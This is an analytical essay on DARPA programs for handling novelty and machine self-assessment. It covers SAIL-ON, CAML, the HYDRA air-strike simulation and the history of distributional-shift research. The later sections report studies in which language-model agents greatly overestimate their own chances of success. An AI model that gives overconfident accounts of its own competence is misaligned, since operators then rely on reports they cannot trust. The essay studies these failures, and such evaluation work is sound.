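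Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied Pentagon funding calls issued between 2007 and 2023. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, they argue that the label "basic research" helps academics avoid thinking about the lethal uses of their work while the funding draws them into a military agenda. SAIL-ON partly fits this description. DARPA called it basic research, but it opened the call's background section with the military uses of AI and expected the university and company teams to support the military test.

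They also describe a recurring pattern, the "one small problem" caveat, in which an agency praises recent progress, names a remaining difficulty and uses it to justify more funding. DARPA's announcement of SAIL-ON roughly follows this pattern, citing AI's mastery of Go and chess and then its failure in changing conditions. But almost any research proposal has to say what is still unsolved, and following the pattern doesn't show whether the difficulty is real. The evidence that learned systems fail in unfamiliar conditions suggests that the difficulty DARPA named was real.

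### CAML and the competence report

CAML was meant to make a machine report how well it performs in particular conditions. Its manager, Jiangying Zhou, explained in DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) that a machine should be able to report that it did well in some conditions but had little experience of others. A person could then make a better choice.

DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* lists three uses for a machine's reports on its own competence: choosing a machine for a task, deciding how much autonomy to give it, and adapting its behaviour to the conditions. For example, a commander might pick the drone with the best record in rain, let it search alone by day but not at night, and have it fly lower in fog.

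DARPA's reasons combined several military needs. Users needed to trust their machines, but they had to rely on traditional testing to predict how competent a machine would be, which DARPA thought was becoming unrealistic as machines and their surroundings grew more complex. If a machine couldn't report its own competence, people also had to keep stepping in. DARPA called this a poor "economy of force", a military term for using only the people and resources a task needs.

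Zhou gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it can tell people from objects with 90% accuracy in those conditions and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99% accuracy but has done it fewer than 100 times.

The second car has less experience, but it is clearly better if it has made one mistake in just under 100 independent attempts. Its true error rate is then unlikely to be above 5%, while the first car's is unlikely to be below 8%. If the second car had made only 20 attempts, all correct, its error rate could still be as high as 14%, and the choice would be much harder. A useful report therefore has to include the number of cases behind the percentage.

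To produce such reports, a system would first record the conditions it had met. It would then summarise its own behaviour as strategies, perhaps as rules such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". Finally, it would combine the two into a statement people could understand, such as "in fog, 80% of truck counts correct over 40 flights".

DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations on military equipment, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Defense One's *DARPA trying to make autonomous systems more trustworthy* (2019) listed driverless supply vehicles, reconnaissance drones and mission-planning software as possible platforms. In one suggested scenario, a person would ask several image-recognition systems which was best at identifying a particular kind of object, such as cars or trucks.

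### Checking what the machine reports

DARPA left much of the scoring to the research teams. According to Israelsen and colleagues, it asked them to specify measures for checking competence reports from agents that did not use those reports to improve their own performance. Otherwise, a drone could forecast failure and turn back, and nobody would find out whether the forecast was right.

Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, describe four measures that BAE Systems used in its work for CAML:

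- Coverage is how well the system identifies the conditions that affect competence, such as darkness. This is not the coverage of selective classification.
- Correctness is how often the system predicts the strategy that the machine goes on to use.
- Fidelity is how often the machine's performance falls within the range the system predicted.
- Reliability is how often the machine meets a requirement set by its operator, such as detecting 99% of obstacles in time to avoid them when it is sunny.

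In one example, a neural network judges distances to obstacles for a simulated car, and a "strategy" is a group of similar patterns of activity inside the network. If the network suddenly switches in darkness from its usual strategy to the one it uses in sunshine, it is probably processing the image incorrectly. An operator who saw only the network's distance estimates would not be able to tell.

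For fidelity, BAE used the Brier score. If *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability of success on task *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the machine succeeds and 0 if it fails, the score over *N* tasks is

(1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. The score rewards calibration, but it also rewards telling likely successes from likely failures. Suppose a drone succeeds on half its flights and forecasts a 50% chance of success for every one. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but its forecasts don't help anyone choose between flights. A second drone also succeeds half the time, but it forecasts 90% for half its flights and 10% for the other half, and both forecasts match the actual success rates. It scores 0.09, and its operator knows which flights to cancel.

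CAML would evaluate how accurately a machine reported its own competence, not how people perceived that competence, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*. DARPA had justified the program by the need for trust, but by this measure it could succeed even if operators ignored every report. Testing accuracy first is defensible, because there is little point in teaching people to rely on reports that are wrong. Somebody else would still have to find out whether accurate reports improved operators' decisions.

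### What survived the translation

| Need | Program | Stated goal | Planned measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cope with surprise from enemies, weather and terrain | SAIL-ON | Act "appropriately and effectively" in novel situations | Noticing a change, and performance after it, by number of novel examples |
| Withstand deception | GARD | Make learned systems robust to deceptive data and attacks | Measures of robustness, and a testbed with simulated attacks |
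| Handle mission changes in the field | L2M | Keep learning without forgetting, within fixed limits | None in the 2017 announcement |
| Know when to rely on a machine | CAML | Report competence in terms people understand | Accuracy of the report |
| Make up for the limits of testing | CAML | Judge competence during use | Accuracy of the report |
| Work without communications | CODE | Carry out a group mission when links fail | Flights with communications and GPS cut off |
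| Obey weapons policy | Neither SAIL-ON nor CAML | None | None |

Lost communications had little influence on the design of either 2019 program, CAML or SAIL-ON. A CAML system's reports are useful only if someone receives them. DARPA asked SAIL-ON's agent teams to reduce the need for human intervention, which would help during a radio blackout, but its planned scoring didn't include a broken link.

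DARPA's announcements of the two programs also don't mention Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. DARPA wanted SAIL-ON's agents to act "appropriately and effectively", but its initial measures covered only effectiveness. An agent that won more often by taking reckless risks could have scored well, unless a team proposed a further measure.

DARPA also divided the Pentagon's two demands between separate programs. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) groups CAML, SAIL-ON, GARD and lifelong learning as contributions to a single property, but the two demands also affect each other. When an agent changes its strategy to cope with something new, its record of past performance comes from a strategy it no longer uses. A drone that had just adapted to a new kind of missile would need a new estimate of its competence just when it had the least evidence for one. Neither program,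 as announced, required a machine to adapt and then reassess itself.

### Did the Defense Science Board influence DARPA?

The Board's 2016 study came out nine months before L2M and less than three years before CAML and SAIL-ON, and the programs' goals resemble the Board's. The Board wanted operators to see a record of a machine's experience or skills, and DARPA wanted them to have insight into its "skills, experience, and reliability". The Board wrote that being aware of a change was not sufficient without adapting to it, and Senator's steps go from awareness to adaptation. In 2012 the Board's task force had asked for a formal measure of brittleness, and SAIL-ON was to produce a theory of novelty, with measures of how much difficulty novelty caused AI systems.

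But DARPA cited neither study in its announcements of the two programs or in the technical part of the SAIL-ON call. The omission proves little, because that part of the call cites no publications. The link between the studies and the programs is an inference from dates and shared ideas.

Shared ideas are weak evidence of influence when many people hold them. Suppose similarities like these had a 90% chance of arising if the Board influenced DARPA, and a 60% chance if both instead drew on the same researchers and well-known failures. The similarities would then multiply the odds of influence by only 1.5.

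DARPA's other work makes a common source more likely. In the same 2019 budget request, the agency described a program on machine common sense that would help AI behave reasonably in unforeseen situations, and another on learning from fewer labelled examples for use in unpredictable environments. It also planned to begin work on AI that could handle "unknown unknowns gracefully" without first solving the "AI Complete problem" of building human-level intelligence. This planned work sounds very much like SAIL-ON. The phrasing comes from computer science, as does DARPA's main argument in the SAIL-ON call, that earlier AI methods had failed to handle novelty.

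The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, was watching both programs. Its summary in *SAIL-ON* closely follows DARPA's own description and gives no separate reason for the office's interest, so that interest is at most weak evidence of a link with the Board's advice on testing. The evidence of influence is slightly stronger for Assured Autonomy, because the trade press quoted the Board's 2016 study when reporting the program's launch.

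Researchers also influenced the military. Widder and colleagues argue that what laboratories can offer helps shape the military's priorities, and the design of SAIL-ON gives this view some support. DARPA invited applicants to choose the domains, correct the hierarchy of novelty and suggest measures. Researchers had good reason to propose games, which have clear rules and existing game-playing programs to compare against. The Board's studies may have made such research easier to justify inside the Pentagon, but the public evidence doesn't show that they caused it.

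### Later programs

DARPA continued this line of work after 2019. Learning Introspective Control (LINC), launched in 2021, aimed to help vehicles and robots stay under control after damage or other events their designers hadn't predicted. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, issued in June 2022, called for systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical reasoning, partly because engineers can check the logical part more easily.

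Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which followed in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do. This goal is closer to the Board's request for a measure of brittleness than to the goal of building a machine that judges itself. SAIL-ON had replaced the opponent with a generator, but SABER, launched in 2025, brings the opponent back as a red team.

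## Whether machines have met the demand

Machines have partly met the demand to handle surprise but have made less progress in judging their own limits. By 2023, an agent from SAIL-ON could detect and cope with nearly all the rule changes that independent testers made to Monopoly. In a realistic combat simulator, a similar agent detected almost every change but then often failed to complete its mission. General-purpose language models can now work around many changes to a computer system without retraining, but still greatly overestimate their chances of success.

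### Monopoly with changed rules

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests. *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?* (Baker, 2020) gives examples of possible changes, such as ending the game after 100 turns or letting players build houses without owning a full set of properties. In each trial of 100 games, the testers made one change partway through and left it in place. The agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed. Kejriwal and Thomas write that the testers kept secret the software that generated the changes.

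Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, reported results from an early round. Their agent played three simple opponents and won 76% of games under the normal rules. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the change. By that standard, it detected 75 to 90% of changes to attributes such as rents, but only 40 to 48% of new classes, such as a new kind of property or action. After the hardest new classes appeared, it won only 29% of games.

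When the testers moved properties around the board or changed their colour sets, the agent detected the change in only 32 to 52% of trials but still won 75 to 82% of games. An agent can evidently cope with a change it hasn't noticed, which is one reason DARPA uses two separate scores.

Two years later, a new agent from the same two universities, Arizona State and Tufts, did much better. The agent, described in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023), predicts the state of the game after each move and compares the prediction with the result. Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, which is usually $50. The agent predicts a balance of $450, but the actual balance is $477. It then looks for a fine that would explain the result, finds that only $23 fits, and uses that figure in its plans.

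The outside testers tried more than 60 changes in at least 600 runs of 100 games. The agent detected every change in eight of nine categories and 80% in the ninth, with no false alarms. It missed some changes that took effect only when a player did something specific, such as collecting all the green properties, which the agent might never do. Its win rate rose after the change in four categories and fell in five, and the largest drop was from 86% to 79%.

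These are strong results, but much of the success came from ordinary skill at Monopoly. In the team's own tests, a version of the agent without the novelty software still won 68 to 76% of games with changed rules, while the full version won 82 to 90%. The testers had also released small sets of past changes to help the teams prepare for later rounds.

Monopoly also makes rule changes easy to detect, because the software gives the agent exact figures for cash and rent. A balance that is $27 too high is almost proof that a rule has changed. However, the agent did not model its opponents' strategies, so it had no direct way to detect a change in their tactics. Thai and colleagues thought the agent had the most room to improve here, and detecting such changes is also the ability an army would most need.

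### A simulated air strike

In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (2023), Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues tested an agent called HYDRA on a simulated military mission. The team came from a Navy laboratory, the research institute SRI International and other organisations. HYDRA's aircraft had to destroy a radar station while avoiding enemy surface-to-air missiles.

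HYDRA works much like the Monopoly agent. It plans with a model of the world and compares the outcome of each battle with its prediction. If the difference is too large, it searches for a change to the model that would explain what happened. In each campaign of 20 battles, a randomly chosen novelty appeared in a random battle. The team also ran a baseline agent that never revised its model.

| Change | Detected | False alarms | Target destroyed before | Target destroyed after | Aircraft survived after |
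|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site that must not be hit lies near the target | 100% | 0% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Enemy missiles fly further | 100% | 22% | 78% | 9% | 64% |
| An enemy site survives more hits | 100% | 17% | 83% | 64% | 93% |
| Severe weather | 94% | 0% | 100% | 71% | 100% |

The baseline agent never destroyed the target after any of these changes, and it lost its aircraft every time the missile range increased. HYDRA's 5% in the first row is a success, because the team designed it to abandon the attack if a protected site was nearby. HYDRA hit the protected site in 5% of battles, while the baseline hit it in all of them. Chadwick and colleagues had proposed a scoring rule that would reward this kind of caution by giving half a point for a safe abort.

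The second row shows the most discouraging result. HYDRA always detected the longer missile range but destroyed the target in only 9% of the later battles. In a simpler simulator with less randomness, it had destroyed the target every time after the same kind of change, though it often lost an aircraft. Part of the drop may be because the team had not fully adapted HYDRA's model to the more realistic simulator.

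The percentages fit a single campaign of 20 battles for each change. For missile range, the figures would match 9 battles before the change and 11 after, with the target destroyed in one of the 11. If so, the true success rate after the change could be as high as about 40%, and the 22% false alarm rate comes from only two battles. The fall from 78% to 9% is still unlikely to be due to chance.

HYDRA's engineers had also chosen by hand which features of its model it could revise, including missile range, weather zones and how many hits an enemy site could take. The changes in the test closely matched that list. When advanced enemy fighters appeared in the simpler simulator, HYDRA often wrongly revised its model to give the ground missiles a longer range. It then took a wider route, which happened to avoid the fighters too. An enemy could exploit an error like this by placing a threat on the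 wider route.

HYDRA revised its model only after a battle, so it had to lose an aircraft before it learned about the longer-range missiles. Chao and colleagues left adapting mid-mission to future work.

### Self-assessment under CAML

BAE Systems worked with MIT to develop its MindfuL software for CAML and announced a first release in July 2020. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*, this version could detect when a machine-learning system entered an environment it had not been trained for. A BAE scientist told Avionics International that testing at that stage focused on classifying images and identifying objects. Neither outlet reported how often the software detected a new environment or raised a false alarm.

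MindfuL measures unfamiliarity with relative entropy, which compares the current mix of conditions with the mix in its memory. If *p*ᵢ is the current share of condition *i* and *q*ᵢ is its share in memory, the relative entropy is

Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

The measured difference between the two mixes is zero when they are identical. If the memory is 90% sunny and 10% dark and the current scene is 20% sunny and 80% dark, the difference is about 1.4, using natural logarithms. This measure works well for detecting darkness or rain. But a new missile launcher on a sunny day might leave the mix almost unchanged, and then the software would raise no alarm.

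Planer and Sierchio of BAE published figures from the second year of the program. They used a simulator to produce 80,000 road images in conditions such as rain, snow and darkness, and used half of them to train a neural network to judge the distance to obstacles. The monitoring software identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected the network's competence. It predicted which strategy the network would use 90% of the time, and this rose to 100% when it could give a range of likely strategies instead of one.

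The software scored 80% for predicting the network's performance when it had to summarise the conditions in a few broad combinations, and 99% when every detail was available. An operator in a hurry would probably want the short summary, even though it is less accurate.

These results show that a machine can learn how well it performs in conditions it has met before. They are weak evidence about new conditions, because the images all came from one simulator and, apparently, one list of conditions. BAE was also assessing its own software. Israelsen and colleagues point out that high self-confidence does not by itself show that a self-assessment is valid, since much of the evidence behind it comes from the machine's own model of the task.

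### Language models in altered computer systems

In 2020 Kejriwal told Baker that an AI had to be retrained to handle any change it was not specifically equipped for. This is no longer true of the best general-purpose language models, which learn from huge collections of text. These models can read an error message, work out what has changed and try something else.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in seven models, using tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. An automated system analysed successful solutions by one model, GPT-5.5, and identified an assumption they depended on, such as being able to save files in a certain folder. It then altered the computer to make that assumption false. The researchers kept an altered task only if the old solution failed and a new one worked, and they didn't tell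 the models about the change.

On one set of 140 tasks, the models' average success rate fell from 84% before the change to 53% after it. GPT-5.5 fell from 97% to about 75%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 79% to 29%. Performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model would adapt. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 before the change, but afterwards it succeeded on 62% of tasks and Kimi-2.6 on 75%.

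Strong and weak models differed mostly in what they did after noticing the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 78% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. The weaker models more often repeated what had already failed.

When the researchers added a description of the change to the instructions, the models recovered 72% of the lost success on average. A short message about what has changed can therefore be very useful, but a drone that has lost its link can't receive one.

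Training on altered tasks also helps. A small model trained on ordinary tasks and altered versions of them succeeded on about 30% of new altered tasks, compared with 11% for the same model trained only on ordinary ones. On a second set of tasks from another source, success rose only from 3% to 5%, so most of what the model learned applied only to the kind of task it had practised.

This experiment is closer to facing an enemy than SAIL-ON's random changes were, because the automated system studied how an agent worked and then broke something it relied on. But the system made only one change per task and discarded any task that had become impossible, which an enemy would have no reason to do. A computer terminal also gives an agent clear error messages and usually lets it try again. Success there is weak evidence about software that must fly an aircraft or drive a vehicle from camera images,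 where one mistake may be fatal.

### Language models predicting their own success

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of completing each of 100 terminal tasks before starting it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three other models judge finished solutions to 100 programming tasks, each reviewing work by a copy of itself.

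| Model | When it made the estimate | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Before starting | About 80% | 42% |
| Tmax-9B | Before starting | About 77% | 55% |
| GLM-5.2 | Before starting | About 86% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After finishing | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After finishing | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After finishing | 61% | 27% |

The models' estimates of their chances of success barely follow their ability. The first three models succeeded between 42% and 73% of the time, but their average estimates were all between 77% and 86%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

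Even GLM-5.2, the best calibrated of the three, had a Brier score of 0.21 on these tasks, where lower is better. Predicting its average success rate of 73% for every task would have scored 0.20 or lower. This comparison is a little unfair because it requires knowing the average beforehand, but a buyer could measure that in tests if the test tasks resembled those in actual use.

The two smaller models can run on a consumer device, so they matter most for machines that must work without a communications link. They were also the most overconfident. On a harder set of tasks, all three models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so their overconfidence grew by 2 to 3 percentage points.

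Models have some sense of what they can do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, although all overestimated their success. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were unreliable. However, the models were more accurate on cases where they gave more extreme probabilities, which could help decide which cases to decline.

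A statistical correction can remove much of the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But it didn't change the order of the estimates, and the model rated a successful solution above a failed one only 58% of the time. An operator would still not know which jobs to check, even though the estimates would be accurate on average.

Doubts that arise during a task are not much more useful. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually became less confident as they worked, but by about the same amount whether they were going to succeed or fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains why estimates made during a task can look better than they are. Failed and successful attempts tend to differ in length, so a method that only counts steps can do as well as one that detects trouble. In one test,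 a small model with no training in self-assessment gave the same estimate, 50%, for all 64 tasks before starting them.

Asking another model doesn't solve the problem either. On 87% of tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed before starting about whether they would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. Telling a reviewer to look for bugs worked better. The share of failed solutions that received a confident estimate fell from 72% to 45%.

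A hidden change in the environment would make forecasts less accurate. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the instructions didn't change when the environment did, so a forecast based on the instructions alone couldn't change either. A model that correctly predicted 84% success on the original tasks would overestimate success on the altered ones by 31 points.

### A mathematical limit on detecting the unfamiliar

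Better training can't remove this problem entirely. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on a share *f* of familiar inputs. Because *f* is an average, some of those inputs must trigger the alarm with probability *f* or less. If a new object produces only those inputs, the detector will catch it at a rate of *f* at most. An alarm that went off at random with probability *f* would do at least as well. So no detector can guarantee a better result than chance for every possible surprise unless its designers assume something about how new objects differ from familiar ones. Fang's more technical proofs address when detection is learnable.

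The argument does allow good detectors for surprises that look different. Let *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) be the probabilities that familiar and new objects produce an input *x*. Their overlap is *o* = Σ min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)), which is 1 if the two kinds of object produce identical data and 0 if they have no data in common. The detection rate *d* of any method then satisfies

*d* ≤ *f* + 1 − *o*.

If the overlap is 0.6 and the false alarm rate is 5%, no software can detect more than 45% of the new objects from one input each. If a heat sensor reduces the overlap to 0.1, the limit rises to 95%. Engineers can therefore sometimes gain more from another sensor than from a better model. Observing an object for longer can also reduce the overlap.

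A machine can also detect a surprise from its consequences. HYDRA detected the longer missile range because an aircraft didn't come back, which would work even if the launcher looked the same as before. This method detects almost any harmful novelty, but only after the harm is done.

### From games to an enemy who adapts

Failures in these tests are better evidence about war than successes are, because an enemy would choose more damaging changes than those in the tests and keep making new ones as the machine adapted. Suppose an agent fails in the first battle after each change and succeeds in three-quarters of the battles after that, which is roughly HYDRA's record in severe weather. If conditions change once every 20 battles, it succeeds in 71% of them. If they change every second battle, it succeeds in 37.5%, and if they change every battle, it never succeeds. Unlike the weather, an enemy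 might well respond to what HYDRA learns, for example by moving its missiles once HYDRA has learned to avoid them.

The tests may also understate what a force could do with such machines. The agents mostly worked alone, whereas a military unit has intelligence reports and engineers. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that telling an agent what has changed recovers most of the lost performance. Newer models may do better than those tested. A general-purpose model has also been trained on text about missiles and decoys, while HYDRA could use only the features its engineers had listed.

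The evidence supports using adaptive machines where conditions change slowly, the machine can recover from a first mistake and someone can check its work. It doesn't support letting a machine decide from its own confidence whether to continue an armed mission after losing contact. In the earlier example, where hitting the wrong target was nine times as bad as success was good, the drone should continue only if its chance of success was above 90%. With an estimate 13 points too high, like GLM-5.2's, it would continue even when its true chance was as low as 78%.

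## Military novelty concerns and civilian research on distributional shift

DARPA commissioned agents like HYDRA for military reasons, while technology companies built general-purpose language models to sell. Both do worse when their surroundings change. Civilian researchers studied this weakness, usually calling it distributional shift, long before SAIL-ON, but the Pentagon's studies can give the impression that the military worried about it first and civilian work on AI safety followed. Saying the military came first could mean that it stated the problem first, that it paid for the research, or that its ideas shaped civilian researchers' goals, and the evidence differs for each.

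### Who stated the problem first

Statisticians have had methods for detecting changes in a stream of data since at least 1955. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, covered them in his presidential address to the main association of AI researchers. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he explains that a standard approach compares the latest *k* observations with the *k* before them, so it detects a change only after a delay.

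In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira published a method for "covariate shift", in which the mix of inputs *x* changes but the right answer *y* for each input stays the same. If *p*₀ is the distribution in training and *p*\* the distribution in use, the assumption is that

*p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*).

Engineers can then give each old example the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*) and estimate performance in the new conditions. Suppose a drone's software correctly classifies 95% of 900 desert images and 70% of 100 snow images, for an average of 92.5%. In the drone's next location, half the images will show desert and half will show snow. Each desert image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each snow image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average is 82.5%, which engineers can calculate without labeling any new images.

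The method fails for a new missile launcher. No old image shows one, so *p*₀(*x*) is zero and no weight can make up for the missing example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, calls the method's assumption very strong and untestable, and warns that it could lead to silent failures.

By 2009 there was a book on dataset shift. At about that time, Pan and Yang wrote in *A Survey on Transfer Learning* that many algorithms assumed training and future data had the same distribution, and that this assumption often failed in practice. They wanted to avoid the expense of labelling new data.

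The military has a better claim to have asked early for whole machines that could cope with surprise. *Systems That Know What They're Doing* (Brachman, 2002), a speech by the head of DARPA's information-processing office, called for computers that could respond intelligently to things they had never encountered. In an article that November for the CRA, an association of computing researchers, the office described future systems that would look after themselves in a "self-aware" way and respond to surprise as robustly as natural systems do.

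This was ten years before the Defense Science Board's first study of autonomy. But the office was talking about computers in general. It wanted them to do more of their own maintenance, and IBM was promoting a similar idea as "autonomic computing". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had already made the underlying complaint in an interview published in 1996, when he said that almost any error would paralyse a typical program, whereas a person would find another way to proceed.

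| Date | Statistics and civilian AI | US military |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Early work on detecting change points | |
| 2000 | Shimodaira on covariate shift | |
| 2002 | | DARPA's computing office asks for systems that handle surprise |
| 2005 | | DARPA calls for research on transfer learning |
| 2009 | Book on dataset shift | |
| 2012 | | Defense Science Board's first autonomy study |
| February 2016 | Dietterich gives his address | |
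| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Defense Science Board's second autonomy study |
| 2017 | Dietterich publishes his address | DARPA announces L2M |
| 2019 | | DARPA announces CAML and SAIL-ON |
| 2021 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | |

In *Concrete Problems*, a model "performs reasonably" in new conditions if it often does well there and can detect when it is doing badly. These criteria are close to the Pentagon's two demands, but *Concrete Problems* and the Defense Science Board's report are unlikely to have drawn on each other. Both came out in June 2016, and the Board had finished gathering information in August 2015. Dietterich had spoken at the association's 2016 conference in Phoenix before either appeared. The Board's 2012 study came early enough to influence both civilian works, so the dates alone can't show whether military work influenced civilian research.

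### Who paid for it

The military doesn't appear to have paid for the civilian agendas themselves. *Concrete Problems* acknowledges support from Google Brain, an AI laboratory, and a grant to one of its authors, Paul Christiano, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Dietterich acknowledges the same institute and the National Science Foundation, which funds civilian science. Dietterich's grant from the institute was for $200,000 and supported work on robust AI that detects anomalies, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*.

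DARPA did fund some of the earlier research these agendas drew on. In 2005 its computing office called for work on transfer learning, which it described as applying knowledge from earlier tasks to novel ones. *Concrete Problems* cites a theory of programs that must either answer accurately or output "I don't know." The researchers who developed that theory acknowledged funding from DARPA and the National Science Foundation when they first presented it.

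Dietterich cites a 2006 method, funded by the same two agencies, for adapting language software to a new kind of text. The researchers trained the software to label parts of speech in articles from *The Wall Street Journal*, then used it on medical abstracts. With only 100 labelled sentences to learn from, their method reduced errors by 19% compared with ordinary training.

The claim about funding is partly true, but medical abstracts have little to do with combat, and military funding doesn't show that a military concern prompted the work. DARPA has backed general AI research for decades. In *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) describe its "persistent long-term support" for systems that combine many abilities and can respond to unforeseen situations.

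### Whose ideas shaped the agendas

*Concrete Problems* cites no Defense Science Board or Pentagon study among its 170 references. Its section on related communities covers engineers who verify aircraft collision-avoidance systems and groups worried about superintelligence, but not the military. The paper mentions weapons only as a form of misuse, citing an open letter by AI researchers.

Dietterich's address cites Paul Scharre's 2016 warning about a single flaw copied across an entire robot force. Dietterich's 2018 paper, *Robust artificial intelligence and robust human organizations*, also cites Scharre's book *Army of None*. Scharre had led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, so an idea passed from someone close to military policy into a civilian research agenda.

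The idea's influence seems to have been narrow. Autonomous weapons are the last of five risky applications Dietterich lists, after self-driving cars, surgical robots, automated trading and the power grid. He used Scharre's point to argue that nobody should deploy such weapons without strong guarantees that the people and robots together would be robust, and he favoured a treaty banning them. The published text mentions events of 2017, so he may have added the citation after giving the talk.

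The 2021 agenda's only link to DARPA's work is a resemblance. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) includes "Robustness" and "Monitoring" among four research areas, and these roughly match SAIL-ON and CAML. DARPA had announced both programs two years earlier, so they could have influenced the agenda. But Hendrycks gives a civilian reason for it, the safety problems that recent large-scale models had introduced. He also divided the subject differently. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), his "robustness" covers both adversaries and unfamiliar situations, which DARPA had assigned to separate programs, GARD and SAIL-ON.

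### The same weakness, found separately

A simpler explanation is that civilian and military researchers were using the same kind of software and ran into the same fault. *Concrete Problems* reports first-hand that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones, yet often assigned high confidence to their wrong answers.

Dietterich encountered the problem while studying insects. His group trained a vision system to recognise 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, which scientists count to judge the health of streams. The system did well in tests. But a net dragged through a stream also collects leaves, twigs and other bugs, and the system had to assign each of them to one of the 54 groups. The researchers tried rejecting low-confidence answers. With the confidence threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the system wrongly rejected more than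 20% of the familiar insects and wrongly accepted more than 20% of the unfamiliar objects.

Neither civilian case involved an enemy, but both faults came from gaps in the training examples, as with the drone that labelled a missile launcher a truck. People working on speech and stream insects ran into the problem on their own, which suggests that civilians didn't need the military to point it out.

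Dietterich also gave a reason to expect the fault in every field. No designer can list everything an action depends on. For example, a car needs fuel and a working battery to start, but it also needs a tailpipe that isn't blocked by a potato. A complete model, even if it were possible, would be so complex that learning it would take an enormous amount of data.

Military concerns about novelty and civilian research on distributional shift did not develop entirely independently, because the two fields shared researchers, methods and some funding. The civilian agendas would probably have included distributional shift even if the Defense Science Board had never written about autonomy, but some of the methods they cite might have been developed later without DARPA's money.

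### One object, on a road and in a combat zone

Suppose the same camera software drives a civilian car and an unmanned army supply truck. Each rounds a bend and comes upon a bulging tarpaulin in its lane. The software has never processed an image of anything like it and can't determine whether the tarpaulin covers a loaded cart or is empty and filled by the wind.

A tarpaulin on a civilian road is probably there by accident. The carmaker can collect pictures of similar objects from its other cars, and the objects they meet next month will look much the same. In a combat zone, an enemy may have put the tarpaulin there because army trucks stop for tarpaulins. Once engineers have retrained the software, the enemy can use something else. The civilian designer has to prepare for an unknown *p*\*, but the military designer has to prepare for one that an enemy chooses after watching what the software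 does.

Civilian researchers do have mathematics for planning against an opponent, though the opponent is often imaginary. Dietterich describes planning for the worst share *α* of outcomes instead of the average outcome. The best plan by this standard is also the best plan against an opponent who can make any course of events up to 1/*α* times as likely. In the earlier example of odd paint, the enemy raised the pattern's share from 5% of vehicles to all of them, a factor of 20, so a planner would have to prepare for the worst 5%. The method gives no protection against a weapon to which the planner's model assigns zero probability, because zero multiplied by 20 is still zero.

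Stopping is also riskier in a combat zone. Suppose the delay from a stop does 1 unit of harm and hitting a loaded cart does 1,000. The car should stop if the chance that the object is a cart is above 1 in 1,000. For the truck, suppose a stop also gives an ambusher a 10% chance of destroying it, which would do 1,000 units of harm. Stopping now does 101 units of expected harm, so the truck should stop only if the chance of a cart is above about 10%. Stopping can endanger the car too, since a sudden halt in fast traffic can cause a crash.

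The car and the truck may both have to act without human help. The truck's link may be jammed, and although the car may have a passenger or a remote operator to consult, *Concrete Problems* notes that asking a person may not be an option when time is short. A car travelling at 30 metres per second reaches an object 60 metres away in two seconds. Both vehicles therefore need a cautious action they can take alone. *Concrete Problems* points to methods for keeping a safe state within reach, which is also the principle behind runtime assurance.

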